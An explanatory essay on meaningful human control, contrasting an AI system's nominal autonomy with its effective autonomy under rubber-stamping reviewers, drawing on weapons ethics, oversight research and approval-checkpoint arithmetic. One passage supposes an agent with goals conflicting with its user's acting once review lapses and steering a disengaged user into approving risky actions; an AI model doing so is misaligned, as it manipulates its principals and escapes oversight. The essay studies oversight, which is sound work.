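# Meaningful human control and the gap between nominal and effective AI autonomy

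## What is the difference between human control on paper and in fact?

Meaningful human control is the idea that a person should shape what a machine does and be able to answer for it, not just be present when it acts. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, but people now also use it about civilian software, such as programs that sort benefit claims or write code. Many of these systems count as supervised because somebody has to approve what they do, but that approval affects what happens much more in some systems than in others.

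A hypothetical clerk in a housing-benefit office works with a program that reads each application and proposes to pay or refuse it. The program cannot send a letter or move money by itself, so every proposal waits on her screen until she clicks "approve" or "return".

Suppose a claims officer reviews thirty of a program's proposed decisions a day, with about fifteen minutes for each. She can read the full application, knows the rules, and can return a file without explaining why. She returns two or three a day, mostly because the program has misread a payslip. She then moves to an office where the same program sends her nine hundred proposals a day, which leaves thirty seconds for each. She sees only a one-line summary. To return a file, she needs a written reason and her manager's signature, and each return counts against her daily target. She has returned nothing since the spring. Both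 offices have the same button and the same manual, which says that an officer decides every claim, but she had a usable veto only in the first. Her approval is now a formality, and a script that clicked "approve" every thirty seconds would produce the same decisions.

Both offices have an approval checkpoint, a point at which a system must stop until a person says yes or no. On paper, then, the program has the same freedom to decide claims in each, namely none. That is its nominal autonomy: the freedom to act that a system has according to its rules, settings or official description. Its effective autonomy is the freedom it has in practice, given how often and how well people intervene, and in the busy office this is close to complete. The clerk there is rubber-stamping, which means approving without judgment, so that the decision hardly depends on what the program proposes. (Her record alone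 does not prove it. The program might have been right every time since the spring, and what matters is whether she would have stopped a bad proposal.)

A checkpoint can also fail when the reviewer has made no mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) deals with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. It points out that the word "gate" in a workflow diagram implies the power to stop something, but a gate has that power only if a rejection reaches the place in the software where the action would otherwise go ahead. The author's own approval queue failed an audit of this, because the small script that enforced the gate stopped doing so when a program file it needed was missing.

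### In, on and out of the loop

A person is usually said to be in the loop when each action needs her approval, and on the loop when the system acts unless she intervenes. The meaning of "out of the loop" is less settled. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, reserves the term for systems whose decisions nobody can override, even afterwards. A system that decides on loans automatically does not qualify if someone at the bank can reverse its decisions.

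The metaphor of a human "in the loop" also causes confusion. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces it to early drawings of remotely controlled machines, in which signals ran from sensors to a controller and commands ran back to the motors, forming a literal loop. A benefit decision has no such return path, because nothing routinely comes back to the screen after the letter goes out. The everyday phrase "keep me in the loop" asks only for information. Someone who hears that a human is in the loop may picture a person steering when that person is only being informed.

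The term "human control" covers very different positions, even among people with real authority. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists several for AI agents, including approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching a stream of actions and inspecting the finished product. A user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of the commands that carry it out, while an operator who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

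### Degrees and functions

Engineers have long treated automation as a matter of degree. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely operated machines, such as the arm of an unmanned submersible, and their work led to a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them down, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out the recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From levels 7 to 9 it acts first and reports less and less, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

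Both of the clerk's offices are at level 5. The scale records what the rules require before the computer may act, but it doesn't measure how well anyone applies them.

A single number for a system's level of automation hides differences between its functions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a system's work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The clerk's program fetches the records and scores the claim almost on its own, and it sends the letter on its own once she has clicked. Only the choice is at level 5. That choice depends on the two functions before it, and if the summary leaves out the payslip, the clerk won't discover the omission by reviewing the summary more carefully. So a person can make the formal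 decision while the program determines most of the information she bases it on. This is normal in decision-support systems, which propose or rank options and leave the formal decision to a person.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels of autonomy, in which the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. An approver is consulted only when the agent hits an obstacle or needs approval for a consequential step. An observer can only read the logs and use an emergency switch. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. It distinguishes this from capability, since a very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action.

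Feng and colleagues define autonomy by an agent's design, which captures nominal autonomy, but one of their own examples shows the definition's limits. If a safety framework treated an agent as risky when it could earn money by itself, an observer-level agent would count as risky, but an approver-level agent would not, because it stops and waits for approval. Yet Feng and colleagues write that the two pose similar risks if a simple approval from the user is enough to start the second one earning. Their proposed test for measuring autonomy seems to have the same weakness. It measures the least user involvement an agent needs to reach a given score, and a user who approved everything unread would still count as involved.

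### Being a link in the chain and being able to correct it

Moving from level 5 to level 6 means the system no longer needs a person's approval to act and goes ahead unless the person vetoes it. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that this is where the person takes on a different kind of role, and they redefine the "loop" terms around that change.

They define a person as in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but, in at least one possible course of events, she intervenes to prevent, modify or override the result. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch. Under this definition, a person whose signature is mandatory is in the loop, even if signing has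 become routine.

The classification depends on the decision. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the driver must confirm each lane change, so she is in the loop for lane changes. The car picks its own route unless she overrides it, so she is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but she may be able to set in advance how readily the brakes trigger. Baum and Laux count setting such limits as an "anticipatory" way of being on the loop, provided people can revise the limits in the light of experience. The other two ways of being on the loop are watching live and reviewing the logs later, which can improve only future decisions.

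They then define a human overseer as someone with systematic preparation who is in a position to monitor a system consciously and, if necessary, intervene to reduce its risks substantially. Oversight in this sense is corrective. The clerk in the busy office is therefore fully in the loop but oversees nothing, and someone who watches a system run, with the skill and the means to stop it, may protect the public better than she does. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people who periodically review an AI system's work, adopts the taxonomy and states that a gate people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

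This usefully corrects the assumption that a compulsory signature must be the stronger safeguard. The clerk in the quiet office is a slightly awkward case, because her signature is compulsory too and she plainly does oversee the program. Baum and Laux can accommodate her, since they allow one person to both complete the decision and check it. But then the two clerks occupy the same causal position and differ only in preparation, information and time, which the taxonomy does not measure. Baum and Laux acknowledge this, and add that nobody has a ground truth for "safe enough" against which to set a threshold. The taxonomy therefore establishes that you cannot tell from a person's position in a process whether she controls it.

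Holding both roles also creates problems. A person who must click before a process can continue is part of its operation, and Baum and Laux warn of conflicts of interest and of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it oneself. AI agents make this combination of roles common. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that agents ask their own users for approval as they work, which blurs the line between user and overseer. The user then has to delay a task that they want done.

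### Humanwashing

An organisation can gain from confusion between nominal and actual human control. Wilson and colleagues coined the term "humanwashing" by analogy with greenwashing, the practice of making a product look kinder to the environment than it is. They define it as using phrases such as "human in the loop" to put a system in the best possible light without disclosing what the human does. The law can reward this practice. The European Union's data protection regulation attaches certain rights only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company has a reason to mention a human but little reason to specify that person's role. Before the term was coined, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser had already distinguished apparent from actual human involvement in *Strange Loops* and asked whether the appearance matters in its own right.

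Wilson and colleagues suggest that anyone who encounters the phrase ask whether the human takes part while the system is learning or while it is making decisions. If the human takes part in decisions, the next questions are what effect the human has and whether anyone has produced evidence of it. They conclude that humanwashing is likely when a human has no evident effect on decisions.

Their paper relies on concepts and incentives and does not count cases, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. The final test may also be too harsh. A watchful supervisor of a system that rarely errs will seldom intervene, so she will have little visible effect even if she would stop a bad decision. Finding out whether she would requires putting some bad decisions in front of her. The charge also suggests a motive that officials may not have, since they can write an unworkable policy in good faith.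 Ben Green compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people work with computers and concluded, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports, that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them.

### Latitude and goals

A system can gain effective autonomy without breaking free or wanting anything, though the phrase "becoming autonomous" easily suggests otherwise. In the busy office, a staffing decision and a daily target gave the program its latitude, and the program itself did not change.

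Deployers often grant latitude on purpose. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes autonomy as a setting that operators can adjust for each task or tool. The setting is part of the harness, the software that connects a model to tools and permissions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Changing this setting raised the agent's nominal autonomy along with its effective autonomy. Neglect can raise effective autonomy while the settings stay the same, for example when the missing program file disabled an approval queue or when a reviewer stops reading.

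Whether a system has goals of its own is a separate question from how much autonomy it has. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs unsupervised calculations in the background all day. It has high autonomy in their sense but can do almost nothing except arithmetic. Conversely, an agent whose objective conflicts with its user's could have very little freedom if a reviewer must approve its actions, as long as the reviewer catches the risky ones. If the reviewer stops catching them, the agent can act on its own objective. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that such an agent could gradually lead a disengaged user to approve risky actions, and they leave open how anyone would detect this.

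An agent can also have less autonomy in practice than its settings suggest. In the Claude Code figures, experienced users interrupted the agent in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to actively monitoring the agent, which is plausible, though the rate doesn't measure whether users stepped in at the right moments. Someone who turns approvals off and watches closely may leave an agent less effective autonomy than someone who keeps them on and approves requests without checking them.

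A system that runs with no human involvement can still have narrow limits. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the rules forbade any human interaction while the competing systems searched software for security flaws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws planted for the contest, produced accepted patches for 68% of those, and also found eighteen previously unknown real flaws. The systems were fully autonomous by any official description, but the organisers had chosen their task and they could not change the contest's rules. People had exercised control before the start by deciding what the systems were for and where they could act.

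## What makes human control meaningful?

The organisers of that contest set limits in advance and then stood back. In the debate over autonomous weapons, people disagree about whether that kind of control is enough. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from this debate. Richard Moyes coined it in 2013. He runs Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, which used the phrase in its policy paper on the United Kingdom's approach to unmanned systems.

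The 2013 paper called for meaningful human control over "individual attacks" and set three requirements, which Horowitz and Scharre (2015) summarise in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and the reason for proposing a particular object as a target. A person must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

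Article 36 gave a fuller account in a background paper in April 2016. The paper starts from the premises that people broadly reject the idea of a machine applying force without any human control, and that someone who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's signal, without understanding what she is doing, does not exercise substantive control. It then names four elements of control. First, the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent to its users. Second, the user should have accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate, including the kinds of object the weapon will treat as targets, whether or not the commander wants to hit them. Third, people should apply their judgment while that information is still current, and they may need a way to stop a weapon that runs for a long time. Fourth, accountability should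 cover the commander and the people who produce and maintain the system.

Control in this sense comes in degrees. When two places are equally complex, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for longer is less predictable, so its user has less control over it. People may enter the area, or the commander's aims may change, while the weapon is operating. Complexity matters as well as size, since a wide stretch of sea can be easier to understand than a small piece of land.

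The words "individual attacks" matter too, because in the law of war an attack is the unit of action that people have to judge. An attack can include several strikes on several objects, but it needs some limits in space and time. Article 36 fears that autonomous weapons will lead armies to stretch the unit so far that a commander could, for example, make one legal judgment about a week of strikes across a province. An operation that looks acceptable as a whole can contain many strikes that would be unlawful on their own.

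### An officer with a list of targets

Accounts of meaningful control are easier to compare using a single hypothetical case. A captain uses a decision-support system that searches drone video for rocket launchers. The system shows her each proposed target with a picture, a map position, a confidence score and an estimate of how many civilians are nearby. She has about two minutes for each one and can reject it freely, and nothing fires until she approves. She is conscientious and accepts that she will have to answer for any deaths.

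The program mistakes lorries carrying drainage pipes for launchers. Its engineers described the problem in a technical annex, but the annex never reached the captain's unit, where everyone regards the program as very accurate. The pictures are too coarse for the captain to see the difference herself.

The captain is in the loop for every strike and takes the positive action that Article 36 asked for in 2013. But she doesn't know what the program will treat as a launcher, which is a large part of the information she needs, so her control falls short of the organisation's standard.

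Horowitz and Scharre begin with the weapons that armies already use, because a definition of control is of little use if hardly anyone in the history of war has met it. They criticise a proposal that commanders must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, since people have fired weapons without it at least since the invention of the catapult. The same proposal required a means of aborting every attack, which would rule out slings and stones. A fighter pilot may have a few seconds to decide, from sensor data alone, whether to fire at an aircraft he cannot see. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control because the pilot understands the weapon and the situation well enough to judge whether firing is lawful. They contrast him with a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and who would have hardly any control over a weapon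 even if each press fired it.

One proposal divides meaningful human control of weapons into three components. The first is that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. The second is that they have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. The third is that the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, give them effective control.

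This standard is easier for the captain to meet in some ways, because it lets her rely on sensors and on other people's decisions, as a pilot does when he bombs a target that a planning staff selected. But her training didn't cover the pipe lorries, so she fails the third component and probably the second. If she had the annex and a sharper picture, she could pass with the same two minutes and the same button.

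### Tracking and tracing

Lists like these name what a person in control should have, but they don't explain why those things matter and others don't. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) looks for the explanation in the philosophy of free will.

One account of meaningful human control starts from the theory of "guidance control" that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. According to this theory, a person is morally responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it was moderately responsive to reasons and was her own. A mechanism is responsive if it would lead her to recognise a strong reason to act differently, and to act on it, in a wide enough range of circumstances. An agoraphobic's mechanism fails this test if he sees someone in the street who needs help, recognises an excellent reason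 to go outside, and still can't do so. The second condition, ownership, excludes actions that result from brainwashing or manipulation. It doesn't excuse a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, because she chose to decide that way and knows that others will hold her to the result.

Fischer and Ravizza think people can be responsible for their actions without a special human power to act independently of prior causes. This lets Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. On this view, delegating part of a decision to a machine does not by itself end anyone's responsibility for it.

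Their first condition, tracking, adapts responsiveness to reasons. A system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. They borrow the term from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have followed the truth had the facts been different. For a system that has to register whether children are at a target, this gives two tests:

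- If children were present, the system would register them.
- If children were not present, the system would not register them.

A good record does not show that a system meets the tracking condition. One image classifier appeared to tell wolves from huskies, but it was detecting snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking also requires a system to act on the facts it registers. If the facts gave the people in charge a reason to call off an attack, the system would have to change its behaviour accordingly.

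The captain's program has the same flaw as the classifier, since it responds to long tubes on a lorry. But "system" here includes the people and the interface, so the system as a whole could still track what matters if the captain could recognise the pipes and reject those proposals. As things are, she doesn't correct the program's flaw. The army could also change where it uses the program. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists might remain under meaningful control if it had its own lane. Similarly, the targeting program might remain under meaningful control if the army used it only in a desert with no civilian traffic.

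The second condition, tracing, adapts ownership. Someone who drives drunk may be incapable of controlling the car at the moment of the crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink. For a machine, at least one person involved in its design or use must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame her for those effects.

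The same person must have both kinds of understanding, and no one in the captain's army does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe nearly the same situation, in which the programmers know the machine's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. No one meets the condition, even though nobody intends any misuse. The point of tracing is partly preventive, because a person who knew about the pipes and felt responsible for the strikes would have had a reason to act beforehand.

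#### Near and distant reasons

A system may respond to some of a person's reasons and not to others. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, place reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on a system's behaviour. An intention to steer right is "proximal", or near. A plan to get home safely is more "distal", or distant, and a society's traffic rules are more distal still.

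They apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla Model S in "autopilot" mode failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The car responded well to the driver's near reasons, and would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also intended to arrive alive, and the car had no adequate way of responding to that. It did not detect the lorry or register that the driver was in no position to take over, so it did not slow down and pull into the emergency lane.

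The captain's program also responds to her near reasons, since it stops when she presses "reject". Her more distant reason is to hit launchers and spare everyone else. A program that served this reason better might pause when her approvals came too quickly for her to have judged each one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a rule under which a car follows a near reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one, so the car may overrule the person at the wheel. Increasing the control that drivers and lawmakers have through their distant reasons can therefore reduce the driver's control at that moment.

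#### Which reasons count?

The tracking condition leaves largely open whose reasons a system should follow. The reasons of designers, legislators or policy-makers may count alongside the operator's. Herman Veluwenkamp argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that a system has to track good reasons, those that actually favour an action, and that tracking whatever its controllers happen to want would be morally problematic.

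Even good reasons may not settle what to do. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, gives the example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal and toss a coin. The captain faces something similar when she weighs a launcher's military importance against the risk to a family next door. Two careful officers might reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake, in which case an engineer cannot determine what the program should propose from the requirement to "respond to the relevant reasons". Kozlovski leaves the solution to later work. Leaving such choices to a person helps only if she realises that she is making a choice, which a single confidence score can easily hide from her.

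### What the design and the person need

Tracking and tracing are too abstract for an engineer to build from. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that designers can work towards, and illustrates them with automated cars and software that screens job applicants.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties for AI systems under meaningful human control. The first is an explicit boundary around the morally loaded situations in which the system ought to operate. Car engineers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated driving system can function. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to specify where it ought to function as well, since a hammer can be used as a weapon but shouldn't be. The second is that the people and the AI have compatible representations. For example, "launcher" should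 mean the same thing to the captain and in the program. The third is that a person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system. The fourth is an explicit link between what the AI does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The captain's system might do quite well on the last property, because every strike carries her name and she knows what that means. It does badly on the second, and therefore on the third, because she is responsible for a distinction she cannot draw.

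In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the person who oversees the system, rather than on the system itself. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

A human overseer has causal power if she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option". She has epistemic access if she knows enough about the situation, including which action would avert the risk. She has self-control if she can decide on any course of action open to her and carry it out. If a job watching self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, this condition fails, but somebody who slams a stop button in a split second may still meet it. Finally, she needs fitting intentions. A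 racist who oversees a university's admissions software might have power, knowledge and self-control, and use all of them to mark down applicants of colour.

The captain has causal power, fitting intentions and, at least until she gets tired, self-control. But she lacks epistemic access, so her oversight is ineffective where the pipe lorries are concerned. This suggests giving her the annex and better pictures, since more effort on her part would not help.

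Some remedies help with one condition but undermine another. Sterz and colleagues note that an overseer who has to justify her decisions may pay closer attention. But if she must file a report each time she overrides the system, and doubts she can explain herself well, she may let through an output she knows is wrong. The benefits clerk who needed a written reason and a manager's signature for every return was in that position.

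### The moral crumple zone

Sterz and colleagues also hold that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. On their account, the captain is not morally responsible for killing the driver of a pipe lorry, since she had no way of knowing what he was. An inquiry could easily conclude that she is responsible, because her name is on the approval, the manual gives the decision to an officer, and the program worked as its engineers had said it would.

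The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern and developed the idea in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a collision. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, she argues, public accounts focused on the operators' errors and gave less weight to the automated systems that had shaped their situation.

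An approval checkpoint can produce a moral crumple zone even if nobody plans it. The organisation needs someone to be accountable, so it requires a signature, which then makes the signer look like the person who decided. Kozlovski discusses a civilian example from earlier work by Kevin Baum and colleagues. Herbert, a personnel manager, rejects a job applicant on the recommendation of an accredited hiring program. The program is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to believe it isn't, and it doesn't explain its recommendations. He can say why he trusted the program but not why it recommended rejecting her. Kozlovski concludes that it would be unfair to blame Herbert for the discrimination.

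However, ignorance is not always an excuse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people who work with such systems have a duty to check in advance whether the system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make that check feasible. If the captain had received the annex and not read it, she could be responsible for the strike for that reason. So whether an operator is serving as a crumple zone depends on what she could have found out and whether anyone gave her the chance.

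### Where the verdicts differ

All of these accounts find fault with the captain's control, but for different reasons. Their verdicts diverge when the details of the case change.

Suppose she has read the annex and can recognise the pipes, but approves the strikes anyway because attacks on any heavy traffic will keep the enemy off the road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, and conclude that such a commander satisfies both tracking and tracing. The weapon does what she wants for reasons she understands, and she is plainly culpable. She also seems to meet Horowitz and Scharre's components, because she makes a conscious decision with enough information to see that it is unlawful. For Sterz and colleagues, she is morally responsible, but her oversight is ineffective because her intentions don't fit the role.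 She would presumably also fail Veluwenkamp's version of tracking, since the system follows her bad reasons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether people govern what the machine does and can answer for it, whereas Sterz and colleagues ask whether an overseer will reduce harm. Because these are different questions, the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A person can have full control of a system and use it to commit a war crime, so a state that wants to protect civilians has to secure human control and also make sure that the people who have it intend to use it well.

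In another version of the case, there is no captain. A commander who knows about the pipe lorries switches the system on for one hour over a stretch of desert that civilian lorries never cross, and it selects launchers and fires at them without further approval. This could satisfy both tracking and tracing, and Horowitz and Scharre might accept it too. They point out that at least 30 countries have defensive systems that fire at incoming rockets without anyone pressing a button for each one. They say people control these systems by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to switch them on and watching in case they need to switch them off.

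Article 36's answer would depend on whether the hour was one attack, because it holds that a machine may not proceed from one attack to the next without fresh human judgment. Launchers many miles apart look like separate military objectives. Sterz and colleagues define oversight as supervision by a person, so the commander would need some way to affect what happened during the hour. Without one, she wouldn't be an effective overseer of the strikes, however carefully she had prepared.

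The number of strikes a person approves is a poor guide to whether their control is meaningful. The captain approves every strike but fails every test, while a commander who approves no individual strikes might pass several tests.

### Is the phrase too vague to enforce?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition the phrase might become an "empty platitude" that only appeared to resolve anything. The complaint was still current ten years later. In the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, points out that even the original policy paper used the phrase in two ways. It asked the British government to commit to meaningful human control over attacks, which reads like a principle for reviewing weapons, but it also used the absence of such control to identify weapons that Britain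 should not develop. Zamani also doubts that a single test can cover both a munition that nobody can recall after launch and a system that plans whole operations in place of a human staff.

Article 36 has answered critics of the word "meaningful" that "appropriate", "sufficient" or "effective" would leave the same question open, and that the phrase was always meant to structure a negotiation about what control requires. Heather Roff, who began working on the idea with Moyes in 2014, recalls in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that Moyes privately called it a "political concept" for getting states to negotiate. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness of their own conditions differently, arguing that no fixed standard of "sufficient" power would suit every system. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants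 it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking.

Moyes's answer is a good defence of a slogan for diplomats, but it does not help a commander who has to decide whether her arrangements comply, or a court that reviews them afterwards. The answer from Sterz and colleagues goes further, since people can apply an open-ended standard if they know what to look for. Their conditions are specific enough to identify cases where control is clearly inadequate. For example, an officer who can't find out what her program mistakes for a launcher lacks epistemic access on any reasonable threshold. The definitions leave open a wide range of cases between hers and the fighter pilot's, and Sterz and colleagues say they do not try to determine how much effectiveness is enough. The objection therefore has most force against a law that used only the phrase "meaningful human control" and left the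 thresholds to whoever was operating the weapon.

### Control with nobody there at the moment of action

The desert example raises a worry about the tracking condition. A system that meets it by following the reasons of its designers or of a legislature might count as under human control even with no human close to the decision. Peter Asaro and other critics of autonomous weapons insist that a person must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. They could fairly object that a theory of human control that lets a machine choose whom to kill leaves out what people wanted from the phrase.

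Part of the reply is that a person's presence may achieve very little, as with the man with the light bulb, who is present for every shot. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* calls the usual demand for an operator somewhere in the "kill chain" too loose, because such operators often lack time and a complete picture, and tend to accept what the system gives them. Another part is that tracking is only one of two necessary conditions. The other, tracing, still requires a living person who understands the system and accepts that others may blame her for what it does.

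Tracking is also harder to satisfy than the worry suggests. Suppose a convoy of refugees drives into the desert area twenty minutes after the commander has switched the system on. Their presence gives her an overwhelming reason to stop. A system that would fire anyway doesn't track that reason, even though she had good reasons for switching it on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accordingly side with the critics about the robotic weapons of their time. They judged that such weapons could not make the distinctions the law requires, and that letting them decide to attack in an unstructured environment would put them outside meaningful human control.

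This reply seems sound as far as it goes, but it depends on knowing how the system would behave in situations that have not yet arisen. Where nobody can establish that with confidence, having a person present who can stop the system is a sensible precaution, though not part of the definition. The reply also doesn't address the moral objection, held by the Holy See among others, that it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide who lives or dies, however well it follows human reasons. Those who hold this view want a human to make the decision, which tracking and tracing do not require.

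### Control across the whole military process

In her 2019 article *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Merel Ekelhof, a scholar of military law and practice, argues that the debate should begin with how armed forces already exercise control, through a targeting process that distributes decisions among many people. She objects to looking for control at the final click. When a pilot bombs a fixed target from a prepared plan, commanders, lawyers and staff officers have normally selected and reviewed the target before he takes off, and he may know little about it beyond its coordinates. Someone who examined only the moment of release would find hardly any control in this strike or in many other ordinary ones.

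*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Roff and Moyes, divides human control into layers before, during and after a conflict, from a weapon's design to the procedures that establish who was at fault. Different people may act at each point, as long as someone can intervene and others can identify that person if they fail to. In a later essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, written after a 2024 conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna, Roff complains that the debate had lost sight of this. She writes that meaningful human control was about "processes and rules" from the start, and never about a finger on a button for each engagement. Nobody has physical control over an arrow once it has left the bow. She adds that a preference for weapons with a human trigger can lead an army to choose an unguided mortar over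 a more accurate system that would do less harm.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had already considered a strong form of this argument. Roorda had suggested that NATO's targeting procedures would keep autonomous weapons under control, because commanders who followed them would use the weapons only where they behaved as intended. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't require someone close to the action in space or time, but a procedure may require a commander to assess things that nobody understands well enough to assess. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would need to assess before releasing an autonomous weapon. The list includes whether it could comply with the law in that particular battle, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, whether her staff could switch it off immediately and how well its operators were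 trained.

Ekelhof and Roff are right that human control need not depend entirely on the last step, and their argument counts against any rule that requires only a human click. But spreading control across a long process also makes it harder to verify, since each person can reasonably assume that someone else has done the checking. Article 36 accepts that many people may supply the information for an attack, but holds that at some point it must come together in an informed judgment. That never happened in the captain's army, because the engineers expected officers to catch the pipe lorries, and the officers assumed that the engineers had dealt with any such problem before the program reached them.

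## How can one tell whether an approval checkpoint constrains a system?

The benefits clerk with nine hundred claims a day has returned none since the spring, but that record alone can't show whether her approval makes any difference. Her approval constrains the program if it would have kept a bad proposal from taking effect. This test is counterfactual because the program may never have made a bad proposal.

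Nozick's two conditions for tracking the truth apply quite well to a reviewer, who should stop a proposal if it is harmful and let it through if it is acceptable. The second condition matters because a reviewer who refuses everything meets the first.

### The arithmetic of a checkpoint

Over many proposals, three numbers make the test measurable:

- p is the share of proposals that are harmful.
- d, the detection rate, is the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer stops.
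- f, the false-alarm rate, is the share of acceptable proposals that she stops.

Suppose a share p of proposals is harmful, and a reviewer stops a share d of the harmful proposals and a share f of the harmless ones. Harmful proposals that get through make up p(1 − d) of all proposals, and her approval rate is 1 − [pd + (1 − p)f]. A harmful proposal counts towards d only if it actually stops. If she notices the problem but her rejection never reaches the software, the proposal doesn't count.

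When d equals f, the reviewer is as likely to reject a good proposal as a bad one, so her answer carries no information, and the harmful share among the proposals she approves is still p. This is the case if she approves everything, which makes both rates zero, or if she rejects one proposal in ten at random. Random rejection blocks a tenth of the harm, but it also blocks a tenth of the useful work, and the organisation could get the same result by running the program a tenth less.

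The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave hiring and lending professionals recommendations from two programs, only one of which aimed to reduce bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. Their review may have caught other kinds of error, but it did not guard against unfairness.

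Suppose a program makes 10,000 proposals, 1% of which are harmful, and three reviewers each see every proposal.

| Reviewer | d | f | Harmful stopped | Acceptable stopped | Approval rate | Harmful approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 14% | 3% | 14 | 297 | 96.9% | 86 |
| Careful | 90% | 2.23% | 90 | 221 | 96.9% | 10 |
| Random | 3.11% | 3.11% | 3 | 308 | 96.9% | 97 |

All three approve about 97% of proposals, yet the inattentive reviewer lets through more than eight times as many harmful ones as the careful reviewer. The inattentive reviewer's detection rate is realistic enough, since people caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands in a test of coding agents described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate alone therefore doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because nearly every proposal deserves approval when harmful ones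 are rare.

The approval rate does set an upper limit on d, though. A reviewer can't have stopped more harmful proposals than she rejected in total, so d is at most her rejection rate divided by p. If 1% of proposals are harmful, a 3% rejection rate is consistent with any value of d. If 10% are harmful, she caught at most 30% of them.

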